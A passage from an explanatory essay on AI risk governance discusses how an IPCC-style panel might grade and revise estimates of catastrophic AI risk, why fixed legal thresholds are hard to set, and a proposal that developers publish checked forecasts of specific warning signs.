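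The grades would also need frequent revision. The OECD article says that the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and another two years to produce its first report, while some people in the AI industry expected human-level AI within three years. Morse and colleagues proposed a half-yearly report from each working group, with an update six months later. Even then, each grade should carry a date and the names of the models it covers. The Global Observatory adds that a panel should use the same method each year so that people can tell whether the risk has changed. If the panel changes a definition, it could publish one year's grades under both the old and new versions.

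Laws make this harder because they often need a sharp threshold. The Global Observatory describes a five-level classification of food insecurity in which crossing a set level can trigger international help. A similar trigger for AI might be a 1% chance of extinction, but the tournament's two medians fall on either side of 1%, so the result would depend on whose forecast the law named. The IPCC's terms would work no better, because their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Companies would also fight over the choice between two neighbouring words as hard as delegations do at IPCC meetings.

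Legal duties would be easier to attach to things people can observe, such as whether a model can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of such milestones could be useful, because forecasters can build up a record on them, but they warn that the definitions can be too narrow. Metaculus forecasters, for example, gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Hickman also thinks that much of the value for policymakers comes from identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe. So people on both sides of the argument could accept a rule that required developers to publish numerical forecasts of specific warning signs and required those forecasts to be checked. Legislators would still have to judge how much each warning sign raises the chance of catastrophe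 before deciding what a company must do when its model shows that sign.
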